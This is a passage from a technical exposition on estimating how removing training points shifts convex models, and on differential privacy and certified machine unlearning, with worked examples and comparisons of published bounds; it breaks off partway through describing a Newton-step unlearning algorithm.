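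The smallest eigenvalue of H̄ gives a safe bound on the effect of a removal, since no direction has less curvature. However, the bound is tight only if the removed point's gradient lies along the flattest direction, and most training points have gradients with only a small component in that direction. In a linear model, this is because the gradient is a multiple of the input x, and the objective is flat in directions along which the inputs hardly vary.

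Suppose a ridge regression has two uncorrelated features with mean squares of 1 and 0.0001, and λ = 0.0001. The Hessian's eigenvalues are then 1.0001 and 0.0002. A typical input has feature values of about 1 and 0.01. If its residual is 1 and its leverage is small, removing it moves the first weight by about 1/n and the second by about 0.01/(0.0002n) = 50/n. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue is about 1/(0.0002n) = 5,000/n, a hundred times the actual change.

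More generally, if a feature has mean square σ, a typical input has size √σ along it, and the corresponding weight moves by about √σ/(n(σ + λ)). For any σ, this shift is at most 1/(2n√λ), while the worst case over all inputs of length 1 can be as large as 1/(nλ). An outlier of length 1 along the second feature in the example would cause a shift of 5,000/n. An estimate for one known point doesn't have to allow for such outliers, as a guarantee covering every possible point does.

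### Estimating the shift without refitting

The identity does not yet give an estimate, because H̄ depends on w_R. The influence function and the Newton step replace it with Hessians at w_S, which we can compute from the trained model:

influence function: w_S + (1/n)[∇²F_S(w_S)]⁻¹∇ℓ(w_S, z)

Newton step: w_S + (1/n)[∇²F_R(w_S)]⁻¹∇ℓ(w_S, z).

The influence function's Hessian still includes the removed point. The Newton step's Hessian does not, so any error in the Newton step comes from the curvature changing between w_S and w_R. Under the retaken convention, 1/n becomes 1/(n − 1) and the gradient gains the term λw_S. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) uses that version and traces the method to statistical tests for anomalous points in regression.

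For a linear model, the removed point contributes ℓ″xxᵀ to the summed Hessian, where ℓ″ is the second derivative of its loss as the output varies. The same algebra as for ridge regression then shows that the Newton shift is the influence shift divided by 1 − h, with

h = ℓ″ xᵀ[n∇²F_S(w_S)]⁻¹x.

This is the leverage again, now weighted by ℓ″. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (2018) uses this formula to estimate the leave-one-out error for all n points from a single matrix inversion. It reports timings for the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. With 800 points and 800 features, one fit took 0.56 seconds, a fit with all the leave-one-out estimates took 0.77 seconds, and refitting for every point took 438 seconds. The correction by 1 − h takes almost no extra computation once the inverse is available, so there is little reason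 to use the uncorrected influence function to estimate the effect of removing one point from a linear model.

According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Pregibon observed in 1981 that the Newton step is very accurate for single removals in logistic regression. The influence function can also be accurate when leverages are small. Koh and Liang applied it to a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and refitted the model without each one in turn. The estimated changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

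### How large are the errors?

Let M be a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian of F_R, so that the Hessian changes by at most M‖w − w′‖ between w and w′. Expanding the gradient of F_R around w_S leaves an error of at most (M/2)‖w_R − w_S‖². If the curvature of F_R is at least μ everywhere, the Newton step misses w_R by at most this error divided by μ. The shift itself is at most L/(nμ), so

Newton error ≤ ML²/(2n²μ³).

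If everything else stays fixed, the shift therefore shrinks like 1/n and the Newton step's error like 1/n². The influence function's error also shrinks like 1/n², because its Hessian differs from the Newton step's only by the removed point's contribution, which has weight 1/n. The two methods differ in how their errors grow with the number of parameters.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) worked out this dependence for unpenalised logistic regression with independent Gaussian features in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. They assume that the best parameter vector has moderate length and that d is much smaller than √n. The table gives their results for removing one random point, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, with the size of the shift added for comparison.

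| Quantity | Order | d = 100, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal shift | √d/n | 10⁻⁵ |
| Newton error | d/n² | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gap between the Newton step and the influence function | d^(3/2)/n² | 10⁻⁹ |

For large d, the gap in the last row is essentially the influence function's error. Relative to the shift, this error is of order d/n, the same order as the average leverage, as in ridge regression. The Newton step's relative error is smaller by a factor of √d. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove matching lower bounds, so these are the true rates in this model. The comparison changes when many points are removed at once or when d is comparable to n.

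The general bound ML²/(2n²μ³) is much larger than these rates if the penalty is the only source of curvature, so that μ = λ. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the λ that minimises test error is typically of order d/n. With Gaussian features L² is of order d, so the bound is of order n/d², which grows with n. In the example the bound is 100, while the actual error is about 10⁻¹⁰.

Their remedy is to measure the curvature only near the endpoint of the Newton step. Suppose the curvature of F_R is at least κ within a distance r of the endpoint. Suppose also that, at every point along the step, the change in the Hessian from its value at w_S, multiplied by the step, has length at most c. Then the gradient at the endpoint has length at most c. At any distance between c/κ and r from the endpoint, the curvature outweighs this gradient, so the objective increases outwards. If c/κ is less than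 r, the minimiser must therefore lie within c/κ of the endpoint. These quantities can all be bounded from the trained model and the retained data, without knowing in advance how far w_R is from w_S.

### How much curvature do the data supply?

The penalty guarantees a curvature of λ for any dataset, but a particular retained set may guarantee more. Heinzler and colleagues define the data-dependent strong convexity λ_R as the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F_R(w) over all allowed parameter vectors w. They average over the retained set, so from here until the discussion of the hinge loss n = |R|. Their loss also includes the penalty. At w_S, the gradients of the m removed points then sum to minus the gradients of the retained points, and the gradient of F_R has length at most mL/n. Dividing by the curvature gives

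‖w_S − w_R‖ ≤ mL/(nλ_R).

This has the same form as the worst-case bound, with λ_R in place of λ. It does not depend on the curvature of the removed points, so λ_R can be computed from the retained set without knowing what was removed.

For the squared loss, the Hessian is the same at every w. If σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of (1/n)Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ over the retained points, then

λ_R = σ_min + λ.

With inputs of length at most B and labels of size at most 1, the gradient's norm is at most B(1 + B‖w‖) + λ‖w‖. Heinzler and colleagues bound ‖w‖ by B divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but leave λ‖w‖ out of their value of L. Since λ‖w‖ is at most B, their L is too small by at most B.

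For the logistic loss, the second derivative at an output u is (2cosh(u/2))⁻², which is 1/4 at u = 0 and decays exponentially as u moves away from zero. If ‖w‖ is at most R_w, then no output exceeds BR_w in size, and

λ_R ≥ σ_min(2cosh(BR_w/2))⁻² + λ, with L = B + λR_w.

With B = 1 and R_w = 5, cosh(2.5) is 6.13, so the factor is 1/12.26², or about 1/150. The guaranteed curvature is therefore less than 1% of what the same inputs would give under the squared loss.

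How useful the data's curvature is depends on its size relative to λ. Heinzler and colleagues found that σ_min was 0.0048 for 10,000 records of Californian census incomes, scaled so that B = 1. The table shows λ_R/λ, the factor by which the data reduce the bound on the shift if L stays the same. For the logistic loss, the table uses the lower bound on λ_R.

| λ | Squared loss | Logistic, R_w = 1 | Logistic, R_w = 5 |
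|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| 0.00001 | 481 | 95 | 4.2 |

The data's curvature improves the bound most when the penalty is weak, but in logistic regression a weak penalty also allows longer parameter vectors. Comparing the objective at the solution with its value at w = 0, which is log 2, guarantees only that ‖w‖ ≤ √(2 log 2/λ). This radius is at most 5 when λ is at least 0.055, but the penalty already dominates at those values. At λ = 0.00001 the radius is 372, the factor multiplying the data's curvature is about 10⁻¹⁶², and the data contribute almost nothing to the bound. Benefiting from the data's curvature requires restricting w to a smaller ball during training or showing by other means that the relevant solutions are short.

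Heinzler and colleagues do the second with a local argument much like that of Rubinstein and Hopkins. They bound the gradient that adding m arbitrary points could create at w_R, then compute the curvature guaranteed within a radius r of w_R, using each retained point's actual output rather than the worst possible one. If the gradient is less than r times this curvature, the solution with the extra points must lie within r of w_R. Using the actual outputs can raise the guaranteed curvature considerably, because the second derivative is about 1/10 at an output of 2 but only 1/150 at an output of 5.

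Small eigenvalues are common, too. If there are more features than retained points, some direction is perpendicular to all the retained inputs, so σ_min = 0 and λ_R = λ. The same is true in the infinite-dimensional feature space of a Gaussian kernel. Two nearly identical features also make σ_min nearly zero. Heinzler and colleagues found that σ_min was close to zero for the original pixels of handwritten digits, so they used a random projection to reduce the images to fewer dimensions before training. σ_min was then 0.0002 in 50 dimensions and 0.025 in 15. The projection improves the bound, but it changes the model and discards information about the images.

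Even with an accurate λ_R, the bound can be much larger than the actual change, because it combines the largest possible gradient with the smallest possible curvature, and these seldom occur together. Suppose all retained inputs equal 1, every point has a score of 5 under the logistic loss, and the penalty is negligible. The curvature is then 1/150. The gradient at each correctly labelled point is only 0.0067, so removing one more such point moves the solution by about 1/n, while the bound is 150/n. A mislabelled point with a score of −5 has a gradient of 0.993, and removing it would move the solution by about 149/n if n is large enough for the curvature to stay roughly constant. A confident model is therefore far more sensitive to the removal of a point that contradicts it than to the removal of one it fits well.

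### Where the hinge loss keeps its curvature

The hinge loss has no curvature away from its kink at a score of 1, so the Hessian computed from the data is λI, which comes entirely from the penalty. For a point inside the margin, the influence function predicts a shift of ‖xᵢ‖/(λn), where n again counts the full training set. This equals the upper bound αᵢ‖xᵢ‖/(λn), since αᵢ = 1 for such a point. Unlike with the squared loss, where the influence function underestimates the shift, here it overestimates the shift because it leaves out the points at the kink, whose loss terms counteract any change in their scores.

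Koh and Liang saw this happen in a linear support vector machine trained on the 1s and 7s. They set the derivative at the kink to zero and found that the influence function greatly overestimated the changes in loss. They then left the trained weights as they were and replaced the hinge loss, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth function

t log(1 + e^((1−s)/t)),

where s is the score. As t shrinks, this function approaches the hinge loss. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1. A correlation does not detect an error of scale common to all the estimates, but Koh and Liang report that at t = 0.001 the sizes agreed closely as well.

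The second derivative of the smoothed hinge loss is largest at a score of 1, where it equals 1/(4t). The area under its curve is 1 for any t, and 90% of that area lies within 2.94t of a score of 1. With t = 0.1, for example, nearly all the data's curvature comes from points near the margin boundary, with scores between 0.7 and 1.3. The logistic loss has its greatest curvature at a score of 0, so points near the decision boundary matter most for that loss.

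Even after smoothing, the influence function fails for the points on the boundary themselves. The three-point support vector machine from the discussion of dual coefficients, with λn = 1 and w_S = 1, shows why. Smoothing with t = 0.001 leaves its solution unchanged to many decimal places. The point at −1 has a score of exactly 1, so it contributes a curvature of 250 to the summed objective, while the penalty contributes 1.

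| x | Actual shift | Influence, plain hinge | Influence, smoothed hinge | Newton step, smoothed hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The plain hinge gives the wrong effect for removing either support vector. With the smoothed hinge, the influence function is nearly right for the point at 0.5, which has no effect because of the point at −1. The influence function fails for the point at −1 because it omits the factor 1/(1 − h). That point's leverage h is 250/251, so the factor is 251. The Newton step removes the point's own curvature and gives the right answer.

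Another remedy is to extend the definition of a derivative. In *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, Christmann and Van Messem (2008) use the Bouligand derivative, which may have a different slope in each direction. The function |w|, for example, has no ordinary derivative at zero, but its Bouligand derivative there has a slope of 1 in both directions, because the function rises both ways. They use this derivative to define an influence function for regression machines whose losses have kinks. They prove that the influence function is bounded if the loss is Lipschitz and the kernel is bounded, so a small amount of contaminated data has a limited effect.

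Their formula has the form of an inverse Hessian times a gradient. For the two standard kinked losses in regression, the ε-insensitive loss (zero for small errors and linear beyond) and the pinball loss (used to predict quantiles), only the penalty contributes to that Hessian, as with the plain hinge. But if an appreciable share of a population lies close to the kink, the average gradient changes as the solution moves, and a formula with no curvature from the data misses that change. The generalised derivative therefore helps to prove robustness but is of little use for estimating the effect of one removal.

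*Approximate Leave-One-Out* applies the Newton step to a smoothed loss and then takes the limit as the smoothing disappears. In this limit, the retained objective has infinite curvature in every direction that changes the score of a retained margin point, and curvature λ in the directions perpendicular to all of those points. For a machine without an intercept, the predicted fall in the removed point's score is αᵢSᵢ²/(λn), the same as in the span rule that Vapnik and Chapelle had derived from the dual coefficients. The paper's printed formula for the margin points' coefficients has the wrong sign on the penalty term. For the point at −1 in the example, it gives a loss slope of −1.5 instead of the correct 0.5.

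The margin γ = 1/‖w‖ does not determine how much curvature of this kind a machine has. Two machines can have the same γ while one has a single point on the margin boundary and the other has enough points there to span the whole space. Removing a point from inside the margin can move the first machine's solution in every direction but one, with only the penalty resisting the movement. The same removal does not move the second machine's solution, provided the margin points' coefficients can adjust without reaching 0 or 1.

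## How much noise hides whether a point was in the data?

Someone who knows every training record except one can guess the missing record, fit the model with it, and check the result against the released parameters. This works even if removing the record shifts the parameters only slightly, because exact parameters reveal any difference. Adding random noise much larger than the shift prevents this check, so a bound on the shift determines how much noise to add.

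### Differential privacy

A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set W of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(S′) ∈ W] + δ.

If δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure. With a pure guarantee and ε = 1, an observer who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure of it. A positive δ allows rare exceptions. Returning the exact minimiser is not private for any ε, because two datasets with different minimisers never produce the same output.

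The global sensitivity of a function f is the largest value of ‖f(S) − f(S′)‖ over all such pairs of datasets. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(S) plus independent normal noise on each coordinate, with standard deviation

σ = (global sensitivity) × √(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε.

This choice of σ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε up to 1. If the values of f on two datasets are a distance Δ apart, the logarithm of the ratio of the two output densities is normally distributed, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.84 times the sensitivity, so the mean is at most about 0.02 and the standard deviation at most about 0.21. The log ratio then exceeds 1 about once in a million draws, which is well below δ.

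### Adding noise to the fitted parameters

Output perturbation applies this method to the empirical risk minimiser, which moves by at most L/(λn) when one point is removed. With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the sensitivity is 0.01 and σ is 0.048. In 50 dimensions the noise vector has a typical length of 0.048 × √50 ≈ 0.34, about 34 times the largest shift that removing a point can cause.

The noise affects a single prediction much less. It changes the output at x by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖. For an input of length 1, this standard deviation is 0.048, however many weights the model has.

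These figures assume that both runs divide the loss by the same public number n. If the procedure divides by the actual number of records, or if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record rather than removing one, the sensitivity bound doubles to 2L/(λn) and σ doubles to 0.097. A solver that stops when the gradient has length 10⁻⁵ may be 0.001 from the minimiser, and allowing for this error in both runs raises the sensitivity from 0.01 to 0.012. The calculation is invalid if the model has an unpenalised intercept, because removing one point can move the intercept by much more than L/(λn).

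Choosing λ by looking at the data also leaks information. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) limits this leak by training a model with each candidate λ on a separate part of the data, then choosing among the models at random, with better models more likely to be chosen. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that this takes significantly more data.

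For pure privacy, they use noise whose density at a vector v is proportional to exp(−λnε‖v‖/2). The noise vectors that give two datasets the same output differ in length by at most 2/(λn), so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. *Learning in a Large Function Space* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009) also obtains pure privacy, by adding independent Laplace noise to each weight of a support vector machine. Its proof takes the sensitivity directly from Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability argument.

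| Noise added to the weights | δ | Typical length, d = 50 | Typical length, d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10⁻⁵ | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | 0 | 2.8 | 283 |

All rows assume that one training point is replaced, with λn = 100, L = 1 and ε = 1. Gaussian noise grows like √d and the other two like d, so allowing a small positive δ greatly reduces the noise needed in high dimensions. The constant in the third method is twice what the stability bound requires, so its noise could be half as large.

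A kernel machine's solution is a weighted sum over training points, so publishing it reveals the support vectors completely. For kernels that depend only on x − x′, Rubinstein and colleagues replace the feature space with a random, finite-dimensional one. They draw k frequency vectors from the kernel's Fourier transform and map each input to the sines and cosines of its inner products with them. Inner products of these features approximate the kernel, and the frequencies can be published safely because they do not depend on the data. More features approximate the kernel better but require more noise in total. To match the original machine's outputs to within an error of a, the number of features has to grow roughly as 1/a⁴.

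### Adding noise to the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed adding the noise before the minimisation. Their method, objective perturbation, adds ⟨b, w⟩/n to the training objective, where b is a random vector, and releases the minimiser. The extra term moves the minimiser by b/n divided by the curvature. In a direction where only the penalty supplies curvature, the movement is about as large as under output perturbation. In a direction where the data add a curvature of 0.09 to a λ of 0.01, the movement is a tenth as large. The released parameters are therefore less noisy in directions that the data determine well, even though the distribution of b does not depend on the data.

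The privacy proof requires a smooth loss, so that each output w comes from exactly one noise vector b, found by setting the gradient to zero. With slopes and inputs of size at most 1, replacing a record changes this b by at most 2. If the density of b is proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), that density changes by a factor of at most e^ε′. The two datasets also give different Hessians, so the same volume of b maps to different volumes of w. If the second derivative of the loss is at most c, this contributes a second factor of at most (1 + c/(λn))². The method therefore subtracts 2 log(1 + c/(λn)) from the privacy budget ε and uses the remainder, ε′, to scale the noise. For the logistic loss with λn = 100, the amount subtracted is only about 0.005.

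At the kink of the hinge loss, many values of b give the same output. For example, suppose a one-dimensional machine's only margin point is at x = 1, with a dual coefficient of ½. Every b between −½ and ½ gives the solution at which this point scores exactly 1, and b falls in that range with probability 22% when ε′ = 1. If the point had been at x = 1.1, that output would have had probability zero, so the output can reveal the exact position of a training point. Output perturbation avoids this problem because the stability bound holds for kinked losses and the noise spreads every solution over the whole space.

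As a remedy, Chaudhuri and colleagues propose rounding off the hinge within a distance h of the kink, which gives c = 3/(4h). With λn = 100 and ε = 1, h = 0.1 uses 0.14 of the budget. A sharper approximation with h = 0.01 would need 1.12, which exceeds the budget, so the algorithm raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.026 and scales the noise with half of ε. In their experiments on demographic and benchmark data, objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation.

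The more recent *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) draws b from a normal distribution, so the noise grows like √d. It measures privacy by Rényi divergence, which averages powers of the density ratio instead of taking its worst value. Most of the log ratio is then a normal variable, as in the Gaussian mechanism, and the Hessian adds only a small fixed term.

### How much error is unavoidable?

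Rubinstein and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error by comparing two neighbouring datasets. If the exact machines' outputs differ by more than 2a at some input, no single answer is within a of both. Pure privacy means that the probability of any set of answers changes by at most a factor of e^ε between the two datasets. On at least one of them, the method must miss by more than a with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% for ε = 1. The printed theorem gives e^(−ε), or 37%, which is more than the proof supports. In the earlier example with losses +w and −w, a replacement moves the output at x = 1 by 2/(λn), or 0.02 when λn = 100, so no private method can always avoid errors of almost 0.01. The Gaussian noise at that point has a standard deviation of 0.097, about ten times as large.

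Dimension adds to the unavoidable error. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in a paper also called *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for convex losses. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, sharpened the lower bound on the excess loss to order

√(d log(1/δ))/(εn)

for 1-Lipschitz losses and parameters in a ball of radius 1. With d = 50, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 0.0024, constants aside. The hard case is the loss −⟨w, x⟩, whose minimiser points along the average of the inputs. Finding it privately means estimating d averages at once, and one record can move all of them.

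Output perturbation does not reach this rate in general. Its noise has length about 4.84√d/(λn), which can raise a 1-Lipschitz loss by the same amount. A larger λ reduces the noise but pulls the solution towards zero, which can raise the loss by up to λ/2. In the same example, λ = 0.083 gives the best guarantee, an error of at most 0.083, which is of the order of the square root of the optimal error.

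Bassily and colleagues show that smoothing a support vector machine's hinge so that older methods apply does not give the optimal rate either, but gradient descent with fresh noise at every step does. Huang and Canonne quote a version by Feldman, Koren and Talwar whose excess loss on new data is of order 1/√n plus the expression above. In the example these terms are 0.01 and 0.0024, so privacy adds less to the loss than ordinary sampling error does.

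### When a margin replaces dimension

Even without privacy, learning an arbitrary linear classifier takes more examples as the dimension d grows. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) traces this to the VC dimension, which determines how many examples a class of classifiers needs and equals d for hyperplanes through the origin. With privacy, the number of examples grows faster with dimension. The learner in *Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) needs about d^2.5 × 2^(log*|G|) examples when the inputs lie on a finite grid G, where log* is the number of times one must take logarithms to reach 1 or less. For a grid of 2⁶⁴ points, log* is 5, so in 50 dimensions the formula gives more than half a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

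For data with a margin, *Efficient Private Algorithms for Learning Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2019) gives private algorithms whose sample size depends only on the margin, not on the dimension. Output perturbation shows why this is possible. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, the margin is 0.1, n = 77,500 and λ = 0.001. A weight vector of length 10 has zero hinge loss on the training set and a penalty of 0.05, so the minimiser's average hinge loss is at most 0.05. The noise, with σ = 0.0625, raises the expected hinge loss at any point by at most 0.05. Since the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, the noisy classifier's expected training error is at most 10% in any number of dimensions.

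### Why the noise must not follow the data

Global sensitivity is set by the worst possible dataset, and the actual dataset may be much more stable. The local sensitivity of a dataset is the largest change in f between it and any dataset that differs from it by one record. Scaling the noise to local sensitivity can reduce the noise, but it can also break differential privacy.

The median, for example, minimises the average absolute error, so it is an unpenalised empirical risk minimiser in one dimension. Let all values lie between 0 and 1.

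| Dataset | Values | Median | Local sensitivity | Noise (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five 0s, three 1s | 0 | 0 | none |
| B | five 0s, four 1s | 0 | ½ | σ = 2.4 |

The median of A stays at 0 whichever record we add or remove, so its local sensitivity is zero. In B, one more 1 would raise the median to ½. If we scale noise to local sensitivity, an output of exactly 0 is therefore certain under A and has probability zero under B. A single output reveals whether the ninth record was present, even though A and B have the same median. Noise scaled to a model's own curvature or margin carries the same risk, because one record can change these too.

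### The same noise in both runs

Certified unlearning asks for less. An operator trains on S, receives a request to delete U, and must produce a model that looks as if U had never been there. Let A be the training algorithm and T(S) whatever information the operator has stored about the data. The definition that Heinzler and colleagues use, from a 2021 paper by Sekhari and colleagues, requires

Unlearn(U, A(S), T(S)) ≈ Unlearn(∅, A(R), T(R))

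for every retained set R and every deleted set U of up to m points, with S = R ∪ U. The sign ≈ means that the differential privacy inequality holds in both directions. On the right is a run that never contained U and deletes nothing, but it passes through the same final step and so receives noise as well. Guo and colleagues compare with training on R alone, which generally requires the training algorithm itself to be random.

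A differentially private model satisfies this definition for one deletion without any update. For m deletions, an (ε/m)-private algorithm is enough under a pure guarantee, as Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*. If the noise is Gaussian, it must hide a sensitivity of mL/(λn). To allow for deleting 1% of the 10,000 records in the first example, σ must be 4.84, which in 50 dimensions gives noise of length about 34. The logistic regression solution has length at most 11.8, so the noisy model retains little of it.

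Differential privacy must hide all the records, whereas unlearning has to hide only the deleted ones. Both runs end with the same R, so both can compute their noise level from it. Heinzler and colleagues define the retain sensitivity of f at R as the largest value of

‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖

over all sets Z of at most m points. It never exceeds the local sensitivity at R for m changes, which in turn never exceeds the global one.

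Their proof that this much noise is sufficient compares two runs. Let σ be the Gaussian multiplier times the retain sensitivity of the fitted parameters at R. After the deletion, the operator computes R = S \ U and releases w_S plus noise of size σ. The comparison run also has R, so it can add noise of the same size to w_R. Since U is one of the sets Z in the definition, the distance between w_S and w_R is at most the retain sensitivity. The outputs therefore follow two normal distributions with the same spread and centres no further apart than the Gaussian mechanism allows. Much smaller noise would fail, because a simple test could then tell the two runs apart for the worst Z.

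In the median example, deleting the ninth record from B leaves A as the retained set. The retain sensitivity of A for one deletion is zero, so neither run adds noise and both return 0. The lack of noise broke differential privacy, but it is harmless here because the two outputs are identical.

Setting the noise by sensitivity measured on the full dataset would not hide a deletion, even if that sensitivity counted only removals. Removing a 0 from B raises the median to ½, so the operator would add noise with σ = 2.4 after the deletion. In the comparison run, the full dataset is A, and no single removal changes its median, so the operator would add no noise. The presence of noise would therefore reveal that the operator had deleted something.

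Noise calibrated to retain sensitivity protects only the deleted records. In this example, anyone who sees the output learns the exact median of A, which reveals something about the people whose records were kept.

### How much noise does this save?

The margin and curvature bounds derived earlier can be used directly to set the amount of noise. For the hard-margin machine with unbounded inputs, the ratio of retain sensitivity to global sensitivity is at most √(1 − γ²/γ_R²), where γ is the population margin and γ_R the retained margin. For a strongly convex objective, the ratio of the retain sensitivity bound to the global one is λ/λ_R, where λ_R is the curvature that the retained data guarantee.

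Noise can be intolerably large even when the ratio is small. Suppose γ = 0.1 and γ_R = 0.101, so the ratio is 14%. The shift bound is then 1.4, and for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the output at an input of length 1 receives noise with σ = 6.8, while points on the margin boundary have outputs of ±1. Reducing σ to 0.3 would require the retained margin to be within about 0.002% of the population margin.

Curvature gives more usable results. The next table is for logistic regression on 10,000 census records, with one record deleted and the weight vector restricted to length 1. It uses the value of 0.0048 that Heinzler and colleagues measured for the smallest eigenvalue.

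| λ | σ from the penalty alone | σ from the retained data's curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.00001 | 48 | 0.51 |

At the weakest penalty, the noise falls by a factor of 95, but the noise added to each weight is still half the length of the longest allowed weight vector. The reduction is so large mostly because the worst-case bound is very loose when λ is tiny. Without a penalty, the worst-case bound is infinite, but the retained data can still give a finite bound.

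Heinzler and colleagues compared the two noise scales for λ between 0.00001 and 0.1 on three prediction tasks: whether tasters rated a red wine at least 6 (1,599 wines), income from Californian census records (10,000 examples), and whether a handwritten digit was below 5 (10,000 examples). For both squared and logistic loss, the two scales differed by orders of magnitude at small λ. With squared loss and λ = 0.00001, λ_R is 481 times λ for the census data, 71 times for the wine data (whose smallest eigenvalue is 0.0007), and 21 times for the digits in 50 dimensions.

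The random projection of the digits does not invalidate the certificate, because both runs multiply every image by the same random matrix, which does not depend on the data. Reducing the images to 15 dimensions would raise the factor from 21 to about 2,500. The experiments also standardised the features, which does depend on the data. Means and variances computed on S carry a trace of the deleted records, so a complete certificate would have to cover them.

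### What the operator must know and store

The operator has to estimate the population margin, and the amount of noise added is very sensitive to errors in that estimate. In the example with γ = 0.1 and γ_R = 0.101, estimating γ as 0.1009 is an error of less than 1%, but the operator would add less than a third of the required noise.

Computing these quantities can also take as much work as retraining. To find γ_R, an operator must fit the hard-margin machine to the retained data, and can then release that exact solution without noise. For ridge regression, finding the smallest eigenvalue takes about as much work as solving for the new weights. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute these quantities efficiently. Their bounds are more useful for a private model that is already in use. If the ratio of retain to global sensitivity is at most C, existing noise that gives ε-privacy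 for one record also gives unlearning of m records at level mCε. With C = 0.1, ten records can be unlearned at level ε without new noise or a new release.

Their framework also assumes that the operator still holds all the retained data. Huang and Canonne warn that keeping the training set indefinitely exposes it to breaches, and ask what an operator can do with only the model and the points to be deleted. They measure this by deletion capacity, the largest number of deletions for which the expected excess loss on new data stays below a tolerance a. Training privately and then leaving the model unchanged gives a capacity of order

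nεa/√(d log(1/δ)).

Hiding m records at once takes m times the noise, so the capacity falls as the noise per record rises. With n = 10,000, ε = 1, a = 0.1, d = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the capacity is about 42 deletions, ignoring constants. For strongly convex losses, √a replaces a, and the capacity is about 132 deletions.

Huang and Canonne state that no unlearning algorithm without stored information can do better than this by more than a constant factor, but the claim is false for methods that use the deleted points. The lower bound behind it concerns differentially private outputs, so it covers models left unchanged but not these methods. If the claim held for all methods, unlearning would have no fundamental advantage over privacy unless the operator kept some data.

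Their own hard case, the loss −⟨w, x⟩ with inputs of length 1, is a counterexample. Let training return the average w̄ of the n inputs. When a request arrives to delete the m inputs in U, the operator computes (nw̄ − Σ_U x)/(n − m), which is exactly the average over the remaining inputs R, and rescales it to length 1. The comparison run rescales its own average and gets the same vector. The operator needs no noise and stores only the model and n. The excess loss is at most about 4m/n + 2/√n, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows 200 deletions in any dimension, whereas the formula's 42 would fall to about 4 in 5,000 dimensions. The theorem establishes how much deletion a private model provides with no extra work, after its operator has already given up accuracy for privacy.

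### Noise set by the deleted point

Retain sensitivity is still calculated for the worst point that could have been deleted. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, set the noise according to the point actually deleted. They train by gradient descent and store, for each training point, a running sum of its gradient norms that gives less weight to older steps. If training converges and the penalty supplies the curvature, this sum approaches ‖∇ℓ(w_S, z)‖/(λn), the pointwise bound on the removal shift. To delete a point, they take a few more gradient steps on the retained data, adding noise in proportion to that point's stored sum. On NYU-Depth, a dataset of indoor scenes, the noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold between points.

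| Guarantee | What it compares | What the noise level may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Any two datasets that differ in one record | Public constants only |
| Certified unlearning | Deletion and retraining, with the same retained set | The retained set |
| Per-instance unlearning | Deletion and retraining, for one known request | The retained set and the deleted points |

The smaller noise comes with a weaker guarantee. The comparison run in the last row uses the same noise level as the deletion, although an operator who had never held the record could not have computed that level. The guarantee also does not directly cover a series of requests or a comparison between two different deleted points. Benarroch and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level leaks information about the deleted point, and they assess that leak separately. The leak can be substantial. In the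 earlier logistic regression example, the noise levels implied by the final gradients differ by a factor of almost 150 between a mislabelled point with a score of −5 and a correctly labelled one with a score of 5, so anyone who can estimate the noise can tell which kind of record the operator deleted.

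## How is a trained model updated to forget a point?

An operator can move the model from w_S towards w_R, the solution that retraining would give, before adding noise. The noise then has to hide only the remaining distance to w_R, rather than the whole removal shift. Three algorithms from 2020 and 2021 do this for convex models.

### A Newton step, then noise

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that needs none of the retained data at the time of deletion.

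1. Train as usual, without noise. Store w_S and the Hessian of F_S at w_S, which is a d × d matrix.
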